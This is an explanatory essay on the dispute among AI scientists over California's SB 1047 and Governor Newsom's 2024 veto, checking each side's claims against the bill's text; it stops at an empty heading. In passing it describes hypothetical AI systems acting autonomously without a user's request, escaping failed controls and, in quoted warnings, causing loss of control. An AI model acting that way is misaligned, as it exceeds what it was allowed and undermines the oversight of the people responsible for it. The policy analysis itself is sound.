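# How leading AI scientists divided over California's SB 1047, and what their division did to the governor's decision

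## The bill, the scientists and the governor's choice

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill about the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. It would have required the companies that build them to take precautions against catastrophes such as a biological attack or a cyberattack that cripples the power grid. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

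Some of the best-known AI researchers publicly disagreed over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, while Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it. A California law on AI would have mattered well beyond the state, because California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Newsom's veto message (2024).

### What the bill asked of developers

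Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer's duties began before it trained a model. It had to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by skilled and well-funded attackers. It had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under its own control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, on which most of the other duties depended.

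The protocol had to describe the company's protections, the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and a testing procedure. The tests had to address whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and whether versions modified by other people might do so. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. The company had to put senior staff in charge of compliance and publish the protocol. It could redact trade secrets and anything dangerous to reveal, but the state attorney general could ask for the unredacted copy.

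Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a catastrophe, keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The company made this judgement itself, without needing an agency's permission, and was accountable for it afterwards.

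"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of American negligence law. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* defines it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The bill listed four things for a court to weigh, none of them decisive: the quality of the company's protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with those of other developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. Because the standard would have depended partly on what other developers did, a company that tested as much as it had the year before could have started to look careless once its rivals tested more.

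After releasing a model, developers had to get an independent audit every year from 2026 and file a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. They also had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). They could not stop employees from taking concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. This protection also covered warnings about models too small for the bill's other rules. The attorney general could sue over violations, but the main civil penalties were limited to cases of actual harm or imminent danger.

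The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train one of these models. It set up planning for CalCompute, a public computing service for researchers and start-ups, if a later budget paid for it.

### Which models, and which harms

The bill regulated what it called "covered models". A newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, produced a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

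Under the dollar test, falling computing prices would have automatically raised the amount of computing needed to bring a model under the bill. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, halving the price of computing would cut the cost of that training run to $50 million and take it outside the bill. A developer would then need to use more than 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, was to revise the computing thresholds every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency had no power over the dollar figures, which changed only with inflation.

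In June 2024, Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told TIME that no existing system would qualify. By late September, the law firm Gibson Dunn wrote in *Regulating the Future* (2024) that the leading public models were just below the bill's threshold and that it expected the next generation to cross it. The debate was therefore about rules for models that nobody had yet released, so much of it was bound to be about forecasts.

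The catastrophes themselves went under the name "critical harm", which covered:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, where a model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, where the conduct would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
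- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

In every case, a covered model, or a version derived from one, had to cause or materially enable the harm. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, nor did harm from a model combined with other software if the model contributed nothing material. The bill did not specify a number for "mass casualties", and the last item on the list was open-ended, so judges would have had to settle part of the definition. Everyday discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs fell well outside the definition.

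Supporters described the bill as applying to every developer doing business in California. Gibson Dunn pointed out that the text required no such connection to the state, and thought this might expose the bill to a constitutional challenge.

### The six scientists

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. This technique, which trains neural networks with many layers, is the basis of today's AI systems. Journalists call all three "godfathers of AI". Hinton and Bengio backed the bill, while LeCun opposed it.

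Hinton helped to establish backpropagation, the method for adjusting a neural network's parameters to reduce its errors. In 2024 he was an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, having left Google the year before. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced his Nobel Prize in Physics on 8 October 2024, nine days after the veto, so the prize did not add to his standing while Newsom was deciding.

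Bengio did early work on neural networks that model language and was a professor at the Université de Montréal. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which made computers good at recognising images. He was chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook and also opposed the bill.

Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, directed its Center for Human-Compatible AI. He wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig, and TIME reported that it is widely considered the standard textbook on the subject.

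Li led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. Hinton and two of his students used it in 2012 to show how much neural networks had improved, so both their reputations rest partly on that work. She was a professor at Stanford University and codirector of its Institute for Human-Centered AI, and she had recently founded a start-up, World Labs.

Ng founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning team, and taught machine learning to a very large audience through Coursera, the online education company he co-founded. In 2024 he ran DeepLearning.AI, another education company, and AI Fund, which builds start-ups. He told Fortune (2024) in July that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but SB 1047 was not.

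All six scientists had spent decades studying how machines learn or reason, but none was a lawyer or an economist. They therefore had less authority on the dispute's legal and business questions, such as whether a shutdown rule would deter volunteer programmers or a negligence standard would burden start-ups.

### From introduction to veto

The bill changed a good deal on its way to the governor. A tracking page, FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists twelve versions of the text between February and September 2024. The main events were these:

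- 7 February: Wiener introduced the bill. Hinton and Bengio were already on board, with statements of support in the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*.
- 21 May: the Senate passed an early version.
- June: LeCun asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry", in words that The Nation (2024) later quoted.
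- 6 August: Li published her case against the bill, Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill…*.
- 7 August: Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses in support, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*.
- 15 August: Wiener announced major amendments. On the same day Fortune (2024) published an article by Bengio defending the bill, and eight of California's members of Congress asked Newsom to veto it if it passed.
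- 28 August: the Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), though Wiener's office announced 49 to 15 that day. The Senate agreed to the changes on 29 August.
- 29 August: Ng's article against the bill appeared as TIME's *The Problem With California’s SB 1047* (2024).
- 9 September: the bill reached Newsom. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement in support, which Hinton also signed, as reported in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). OpenAI itself opposed the bill.
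- 29 September: Newsom vetoed it. He had to act one way or the other, because a bill he neither signed nor returned by the end of the month would have become law without him.

Li's article and the supporters' letter both appeared before the August amendments, when the latest text of the bill was dated 3 July. The amendments replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care. They also dropped the threat of perjury charges and a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and set the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. So some of what Li criticised on 6 August was no longer in the bill Newsom received. Ng's article came after the changes, so it can be judged against the amended text.

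The amendments did not win over Li's institute. Its deputy director, Russell Wald, called them "more about optics than substance" in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He complained that Wiener had accommodated a couple of leading companies but had not addressed the worries of universities and open-source programmers. Wiener said he had taken account of the concerns of Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have regulated. Anthropic later gave the bill measured support.

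### What was in dispute, and what moved Newsom

While Newsom was still deciding on the bill, Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, set out the questions that divided the two camps of scientists: whether the most advanced models may pose a catastrophic risk at all, whether the federal government would act in time if they do, and whether a rule against misuse would work better than a rule about development.

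Some of the claims on each side are easy to check. For example, the bill's text shows whether the shutdown duty reached copies that strangers had downloaded. The claims about danger are harder to check, because in 2024 no AI model had caused anything on the scale of a critical harm. Bengio and colleagues conceded in their letter that the "exact nature and timing of these risks remain uncertain", and argued from the trend in what the systems could do. The evidence on danger consists of tests of models, records of incidents and surveys of researchers. The evidence on the predicted damage to innovation consists of compliance costs and the behaviour of companies under comparable rules. Some of the 2024 predictions can now be checked against what happened.

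It is unclear whether the scientists' disagreement changed the outcome. Newsom's veto message names none of them. He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Li had called the bill's threshold arbitrary, and Newsom's objections may reflect her criticism.

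But resemblance is weak evidence when so many people were making similar arguments. Kohler reported that Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from San Jose, had complained that the bill dealt with "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks". In his message, Newsom praises federal work to guard against "demonstrable risks". That phrase is closer to Lofgren's wording than to any of the scientists', but that may be a coincidence.

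Better evidence would show who spoke to Newsom before he decided, what reasons he gave in his own words, and whom he trusted afterwards. On the day of the veto, he proposed that Li lead a group of researchers to work out guardrails for future legislation, according to Fortune (2024). This shows that he valued her advice by then, but not that she had persuaded him to veto the bill, since a governor who had decided for other reasons would also have welcomed the help of a respected critic of the bill. Another test is to compare what each camp asked him for in 2024 with SB 53, a narrower law on transparency in frontier AI that he signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

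## Why Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill

Hinton, Bengio and Russell gave their reasons most fully in a letter of 7 August 2024, which they wrote with Lawrence Lessig. Lessig, the only lawyer of the four, founded Creative Commons, which provides free copyright licences. TIME described him as a founding figure of internet law.

### The argument of the letter

Leaving aside their replies to critics, Bengio and colleagues argued in five steps:

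1. People could misuse the next generation of AI to attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons, and systems that act without human direction would add to the danger. Nobody knows exactly when, but some of these catastrophic risks could emerge within years.
2. The risks are "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing and basic precautions now.
3. Companies have "massive incentives" to neglect precautions, so voluntary promises are not enough.
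4. Congress is deadlocked and federal agencies have lost some of their power, so California has to act.
5. The bill required little compared with the size of the danger. Companies would assess their own risks and would not need a licence, and they would not be strictly liable for a catastrophe, meaning liable even if they had done nothing wrong.

The four claimed that a catastrophe was likely enough to justify precautions, not that it was more likely than not. Whether precautions are justified also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and how much they would reduce the chance of it. Suppose a company could spend $5 million to halve the chance of a cyberattack that would do $500 million of damage, the smallest amount the bill counted as a critical harm. The spending would pay off if the chance of the attack was initially above 2%, or above 0.2% for an attack ten times as damaging. The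 letter contains no estimates like these, but this kind of reasoning explains how the four could admit so much uncertainty and still want a law.

The example also shows that the letter gave little reason to think tests would catch a dangerous model or safeguards would hold. Precautions are worthwhile only if they work, and the only support the four offered was the safety record of other industries.

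They also answered investors who dismissed the dangers as science fiction. If the risks are imaginary, they wrote, companies should not mind being accountable for them, and if the risks are real, it would be irresponsible to be unprepared. The first half of this argument is incomplete, because a company would have had to pay for tests, audits and yearly compliance statements even if none of its models turned out to be dangerous. The argument therefore works only if those costs were small, which the four had to establish separately.

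Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, made the same case for precaution in TIME, citing the proverb about an ounce of prevention. He argued that prevention helps preserve innovation because developers who anticipate problems are less likely to be stopped by them later.

### Which premises rested on AI expertise

The four appealed to their expertise most directly when they said how serious the risks were. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were well placed to judge how fast models were improving and whether more autonomous systems would be harder to control. But the chance of a biological attack also depends on who wants to carry one out and what they need besides instructions, which are questions for weapons specialists. The bill's drafters seem to have recognised this. The final text, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), reserved one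 seat on the Board of Frontier Models for an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and another for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Some people with that background did support the bill. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener quoted Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, when it announced the bill in February. Weber worried that an adversary might steal a powerful system from a leading laboratory.

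The claim about incentives is an economic one. A company that delays a release for more testing bears the cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to strangers who are never harmed, so companies would plausibly test too little. Bengio told TIME that companies were locked in a "race for market share and profit maximization". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the bill written for a June hearing, begins with an open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. But a company whose product causes a disaster can also expect to lose customers and face lawsuits. Expertise in neural networks doesn't help much in working out which pressure is stronger.

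The fourth step is about law and politics, where Lessig had the most authority. In June 2024 the Supreme Court had ended "Chevron deference", under which courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. This made it harder for agencies to extend old laws to cover AI. All four would have preferred federal rules but saw little prospect of them. An opponent could agree with all of this and still think a bad state law was worse than none, so the argument also needed the fifth step, that the bill was modest.

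The description of the bill as modest is mostly accurate, since it created no licensing system. The June version came a little closer to one. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited private auditor before releasing a model. The final text replaced this with a yearly audit, which is still stricter than the self-assessment described in the letter because an outsider would have checked the companies' work.

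### Would the bill have driven companies away?

Much of the letter is a reply to the charge that the bill would hurt innovation and push start-ups out of the state. Companies had been making that charge for months. According to The Markup (2024), Meta told lawmakers that the bill would deter innovation, and Google said it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. A stronger prediction came later in August, when CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) reported an analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which concluded that substantial parts of California's AI-related industries would close or leave. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against the bill.

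The four replied first that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million to train, which is more than almost any start-up can spend. That was true of newly trained models, but not of fine-tuned ones. When they wrote, a company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning someone else's covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. Wiener's office had put the price of 10^26 operations at over $100 million, so fine-tuning on that scale would have cost roughly $30 million at the same rate, and less as computing became cheaper. An amendment later in August set a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, so only a well-funded start-up could still have been covered this way.

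Even with a spending threshold, the bill might have hurt small companies indirectly, for example if big developers had become less willing to share their models. Li pressed this objection.

Another reply was that large developers had already promised to do many of the things in the bill. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, his reply to Li, Bengio (2024) wrote that they had made these commitments to the White House and at an AI summit in Seoul. The sponsors wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that many leading developers were already doing similar safety testing. The Assembly committee agreed that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers said they followed. The claim therefore holds up reasonably well for testing, but less well for enforcement, because a voluntary promise does not let the attorney general sue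 a company for breaking it.

This reply is in tension with the third step of the argument. A company that was already keeping its promises would have spent little to comply with the bill, but the bill would also have changed little there. It would have done more good at a company that was not keeping them, but at a higher cost, so the four could not fully claim both a low cost and a large benefit for the same company. The best way to reconcile the two points is to see the bill as protection against backsliding. A company might be willing to test thoroughly only if it knows that its rivals must do so too, and a law can give it that assurance.

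Promises did prove hard to enforce. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* noted that in 2025 dozens of British lawmakers accused Google of violating its AI safety commitments. The accusation does not prove a violation, but when a commitment is voluntary, there may be no court or regulator with the power to decide whether it was broken.

The four also argued that moving away would be pointless, because the bill applied to every developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. To avoid the bill, a company would have to stop selling in the world's fifth-largest economy. This answers the threat of relocation well, but a company could stay in California and still invest less or hold back a model.

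It also depends on a legal claim that is not quite right, since Gibson Dunn noticed that the bill's text required no connection with the state. That made moving away even less useful on paper, but it might have made the law easier to attack in court. In the leading case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork even though it affected farms in other states. American Innovators Network (2025), an advocacy group, explained in a legal memo that practical effects outside a state are not enough on their own to invalidate its law, but that regulating conduct wholly outside the state might be unconstitutional. California would probably have had a stronger case against a Texas company that sold its model to Californians than against one that did not.

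The other two replies are harder to test. The four wrote that the bill was less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China, but they did not name those rules or explain the comparison. They also predicted that safety checks would strengthen public confidence in AI and so help the companies. TIME reported that polls at the time suggested most Californians supported the bill, but people can support a law without trusting the products it regulates.

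### Aircraft, medicines and Boeing

The four used aircraft and medicines as their main evidence that rules can make a complex technology safe. Those industries support the general point but are less help in judging SB 1047, because their regulators have data that nobody had for AI. Investigators can examine crashes and work out how often they happen per million flights, and drug trials compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not. AI had caused no critical harms to count, so nobody could measure a rate or check whether models that passed a company's tests went on to cause fewer catastrophes than models that failed.

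In 1938, the United States began requiring evidence that a new medicine was safe before it could be sold, after a poisonous preparation had killed about a hundred people the year before. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, wanted AI rules before the first disaster. This was reasonable, because waiting for evidence from many critical harms would mean letting those harms happen.

The bill would have supplied some of the missing data, a point the four could have stressed more. Developers would have had to report safety incidents, which the final text defined to include much more than actual catastrophes. Incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the controls on a model, provided that the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Together with the test records that developers would have had to keep, these reports might in time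 have shown which precautions worked. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

Boeing is a more awkward example. The four cited it to show what happens when regulators let a company regulate itself. They presumably had in mind the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Yet earlier in the same letter, the four cited the bill's reliance on "company self-assessments of risk" as proof that it was light-touch. If Boeing shows the danger of self-regulation, that reliance was a weakness in the bill. The final text partly addressed this by requiring outside audits, but developers would still have decided for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release.

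Aircraft and new medicines generally need government approval before they go on sale, so the comparison, taken at face value, supports a much stricter law than SB 1047. The four might well have agreed, since they called the bill the "bare minimum" and a first step.

### Hinton's statement and the employees' letter

Hinton made a simpler argument in his own statement in February. He said that nobody, including him, had foreseen how far AI would progress when he was training the first version of the algorithms behind tools like ChatGPT forty years earlier. He remained passionate about what AI could do for science and medicine, but he thought the risks were "very real" and wanted "legislation with real teeth". He considered California a natural place to start because the technology had taken off there.

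If experts failed to foresee so much progress, nobody should be confident that the dangers are remote. But the same failure is a reason to doubt anyone, including Hinton, who is confident that they are near.

Senator Scott Wiener's office reused Hinton's February statement when the Assembly passed the bill in August, and again in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. The bill's text had changed a great deal since February, so the statement is poor evidence of what Hinton thought of the final version. His signature on the employees' letter of 9 September is much better evidence, because the legislature had finished with the bill by then.

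According to Axios, the other signatories included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm and to put reasonable safeguards in place.

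The August letter did not include this point about feasibility. People who build and test these models are well placed to say whether a company can carry out such tests, and any signatories still working at OpenAI or Meta were contradicting their employers. But a company that can run a test may not be able to rely on the result, because a dangerous model can pass if the testers do not find the question that would expose the danger.

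Bengio and colleagues also strongly endorsed the bill's protection for whistleblowers, citing accounts of "reckless" development from people inside some of the companies. If a company assesses its own risks, its staff may be the only people who know that an assessment is wrong. After the veto, SB 53 extended whistleblower protections to employees of AI companies, as Fortune (2025) reported.

### Where the supporters differed

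Supporters disagreed about how much the bill would achieve. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the August amendments had badly weakened it, and that it was too narrow in any case because it did little about disinformation, bias or threats to privacy. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he complained that the state could now use it only after something terrible had happened. This overstates the change, because the final text also allowed penalties for an imminent threat to public safety, and it separately listed court orders to stop a violation, which did not require any harm. Marcus still wanted Newsom to sign the bill, mainly as a deterrent.

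Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, told Marcus that AI developers already had a duty to take reasonable care, like everyone else, and that the bill mostly clarified that duty. This is a more modest case for the bill than the August letter made. It also qualifies the four's remark that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops. Fewer rules may have been written specifically for such systems, but their developers were still subject to the general law of negligence.

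They also differed in how they described the worst outcome. The Assembly committee's analysis twice quotes a warning that losing control of autonomous AI could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues did not mention extinction in their letter. They began with people misusing AI and said autonomous systems would make matters worse, so a reader could accept their case without believing that machines might wipe out humanity.

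Supporters described the timing of the dangers very differently. In Wiener's February announcement, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, called them "near-term". Bengio, in the same announcement, gave no date, referring only to systems "beyond a certain level of capability". In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), dated 23 August, former employees warned that companies racing to build AI smarter than people might create dangerous systems along the way. As quoted in DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*, they said that AI had caused no catastrophe only because "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built", not because of the companies' safety processes.

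These views are compatible, since a danger that doesn't exist yet can still be close, but they imply different degrees of urgency. Someone who expected dangerous models within a year or two had good reason to accept an imperfect bill at once, while someone who expected them in ten years could reasonably wait for Congress or for better tests. Bengio and colleagues were closer to the first position and predicted that the need for the bill would be more evident within a year.

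## Fei-Fei Li's objections, checked against the bill's text

In her article of 6 August 2024, Li called the bill well-meaning but predicted that it would harm AI development across the country. She expected the worst damage in public bodies, universities and the small companies she called "little tech". But she also wrote that legislation is "critical to the safe and effective advancement of AI", and she offered to help Wiener write a better law.

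Her article contains nothing about biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, the dangers the bill was meant to reduce. It is almost entirely about costs, so most of it can be checked against the bill's wording. The 3 July text was still in force when she wrote, since the bill-tracking site LegiScan lists no further version until 19 August. Her five main claims compare with that text and the final one as follows:

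| Li's claim | Text on 6 August | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers would be liable for other people's misuse | Partly true | Partly true, with narrower liability |
| A "kill switch" would reach models that people had downloaded | Unclear, probably false | False |
| The bill would cripple academic research | False for direct regulation, though indirect harm was possible | The same |
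| The threshold was arbitrary | Partly true | Partly true |
| The bill ignored bias and deepfakes | True | True |

### Liability for other people's misuse

Li wrote that when someone misuses a model, the bill "holds liable the party responsible and the original developer of that model". Neither part of this claim is quite right. The bill would have imposed duties only on developers, their auditors and the operators of large computing clusters, so a criminal who used a model to attack a power station would have faced prosecution under other laws. The original developer would have been liable only if it had broken one of its own duties.

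But those duties did extend to versions that other people made. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the July text required a developer to have a safety protocol that "provides reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce" a dangerous model or a dangerous "covered model derivative". Derivatives included copies that other people had fine-tuned using up to 3 × 10^25 operations. A company therefore had to consider how others might modify a model before releasing it.

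Li thought this asked the impossible, especially of "budding coders and entrepreneurs", because no developer can predict every use of a model. Marcus replied in an open letter to her that the bill did not require such predictions. It covered only critical harms, and developers had to take reasonable safeguards, not eliminate the risk. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which the Washington research institute Brookings published two days before the veto, adds that budding coders do not spend $100 million on computing. Both replies are correct. The bill had also stated since at least June that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

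Li's objection gets some support from the Assembly committee analysis from June, even though it strongly favoured the bill. Leaked figures, which the committee warned might be unreliable, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is 65 million times fewer. Yet the original developer stayed responsible until somebody else had fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computing that the bill's threshold required for the original training. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety over so wide a range. The bill did not require a guarantee, but that limit stayed in the final text.

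The bill's final text required only "reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model or covered model derivative" that posed an unreasonable risk. Brookings thought this standard was probably less demanding than reasonable assurance but more predictable, because courts have applied it for hundreds of years. It also gave a careful company a clearer defence if someone else's version of its model caused a disaster. The company could argue that it had tested as thoroughly as anyone reasonably would, even though its tests missed the danger.

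The August amendments also limited when the state could punish a company. Under the earlier text, according to Brookings, the attorney general could sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. In that respect the bill had been stricter than Li described, since a company could be sued even if nobody had misused its model. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic proposed that the bill focus on companies that caused catastrophes, the Los Angeles Times reported.

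The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Guide to SB 1047* that penalties now depended on actual harm or an imminent threat, though the attorney general could seek a court order without either. For a first violation, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later ones it was 30%. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and the bill did not cap those.

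Some opponents went much further than Li. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, promoted the idea that programmers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. It based this on a requirement in the earlier version of the bill that developers file safety documents under penalty of perjury. Brookings pointed out that perjury in California means knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake about a model would not have counted.

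### The "kill switch"

Li wrote that every model over the threshold would need "a mechanism by which the program can be shut down at any time". She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model they had downloaded if they feared someone might delete it, and that this would damage open-source development, in which people share and improve each other's work. The dispute was mainly about open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

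An attempt to settle this question had made the bill less clear. Before June, the definition of "full shutdown" covered only machines "within the custody, control, or possession" of the developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also had an exception, in convoluted language, for models released under open licences. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this was hard to interpret, so the Assembly committee replaced it with a simpler definition. Full shutdown now meant stopping a covered model, its training, or all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer".

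The words about control applied to derivatives but not to "A covered model". The bill classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the better reading is that a developer did not need to be able to stop a copy on someone else's computer. The committee certainly intended this, and wrote in its analysis that open-source programmers could "rest easy". But someone who read "A covered model" on its own could reasonably have concluded that the duty covered every copy. Brookings, which accused the bill's opponents of several misrepresentations, found this one "more ambiguous".

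The August amendments removed the doubt by changing the phrase to "A covered model controlled by a developer", so Li's claim is false for the bill Newsom received.

Bengio and Marcus both told Li that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control. They were right about the rule's purpose and the final text, but the bill was loosely worded when Li wrote, so her objection had more merit than they acknowledged. Bengio's article came out the day Wiener announced the amendments, and according to a note beneath it, Wiener's office helped arrange it, so Bengio may have had the new wording in mind.

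Another provision came closer to what Li feared, though she did not mention it. The bill required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources that certain customers were using "to train or operate models". This could have been used to shut down a downloaded model running on rented machines. But the provision covered only customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, so almost no university group would have been affected. Cloud companies can also switch off their own machines without such a law.

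Shutting a model down also did not mean deleting it. Li may have been thinking of the June version, which let the attorney general ask a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights after harm or an imminent threat. The final text had no such provision, although it let courts grant any relief they thought appropriate. A deletion order would have been directed at whoever had broken the law, not at a student with a copy on a laptop.

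### Who is responsible for a fine-tuned model?

Under the final text, fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model only if it cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. If a large developer released a covered model's weights and a university group spent $2 million on computing to fine-tune it, the result would not be a new covered model. A separate company that spent $12 million would produce one only if that money bought enough operations, which depends on the price of computing.

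If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $12 million buys 1.2 × 10^25, well short of the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25. If the price then falls by two-thirds, the same money buys 3.6 × 10^25, which is enough to meet the threshold.

| Who fine-tunes the model | Operations used | Legal duties of the fine-tuner under SB 1047 | Main responsibility for the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, $2 million | 2 × 10^24 | None | Original developer |
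| Company, $12 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | None | Original developer |
| Company, $12 million, after prices fall by two-thirds | 3.6 × 10^25 | All the duties of a developer | The company |

The university could have fine-tuned the model and published the result without writing a safety protocol, hiring an auditor or building a shutdown mechanism, though negligence law would still have applied to it. In the last case, the company would have needed all three for its own version.

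Before releasing its model, the original developer would have had to test whether modified versions might pose an unreasonable risk. It would also have had to take reasonable care over safeguards. It would not have needed to be able to shut down the university's copy or protect it from theft, because those duties covered only derivatives it controlled. Even in the last case it would have kept some responsibility, because its testing would have had to cover whether people could use its model to create another dangerous one.

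Suppose a criminal uses the university's version to do $600 million of damage to a power grid. The attorney general would have had a good case against the original developer if it had never tested what fine-tuning could make the model do, but a much weaker one if it had tested carefully and found nothing dangerous. Li did not distinguish between these situations when she said the original developer is liable.

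The results in the table would have been the same under the text of 6 August, which set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning up to the computing limit would have cost about $30 million at 2024 prices, so the $10 million minimum added by amendment would have excluded nobody until prices had fallen by more than two-thirds. Without the minimum, the university could have reached the limit with its $2 million once prices had fallen fifteenfold. The amendment therefore protected small groups mainly in case computing became much cheaper.

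Commentators on both sides made mistakes about this rule. Brookings said the bill covered fine-tuned models if the fine-tuning cost over $10 million, leaving out the number of operations. It also criticised the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz for claiming the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". But the fine-tuning rule contained no dollar figure before August, so the firm's claim had some basis in the wording, even if few small companies could have afforded that much computing.

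The amendment also seems to have introduced a drafting error. The legislature put the $10 million figure into the definition of a derivative as well. Read literally, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. On that reading, the university's $2 million version would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative.

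This was almost certainly unintended. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, explained that responsibility was supposed to stay with the original developer when someone else spent less than $10 million. A court might well have read the bill that way. Even on the literal reading, the developer had to assess how people could modify its model.

All of this applies only if the original model is covered. Like Gibson Dunn, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) doubted that the bill covered any large model of the time. If they were right, the university could have fine-tuned any open-weight model then available without creating duties under the bill for itself or anyone else.

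### Academic research

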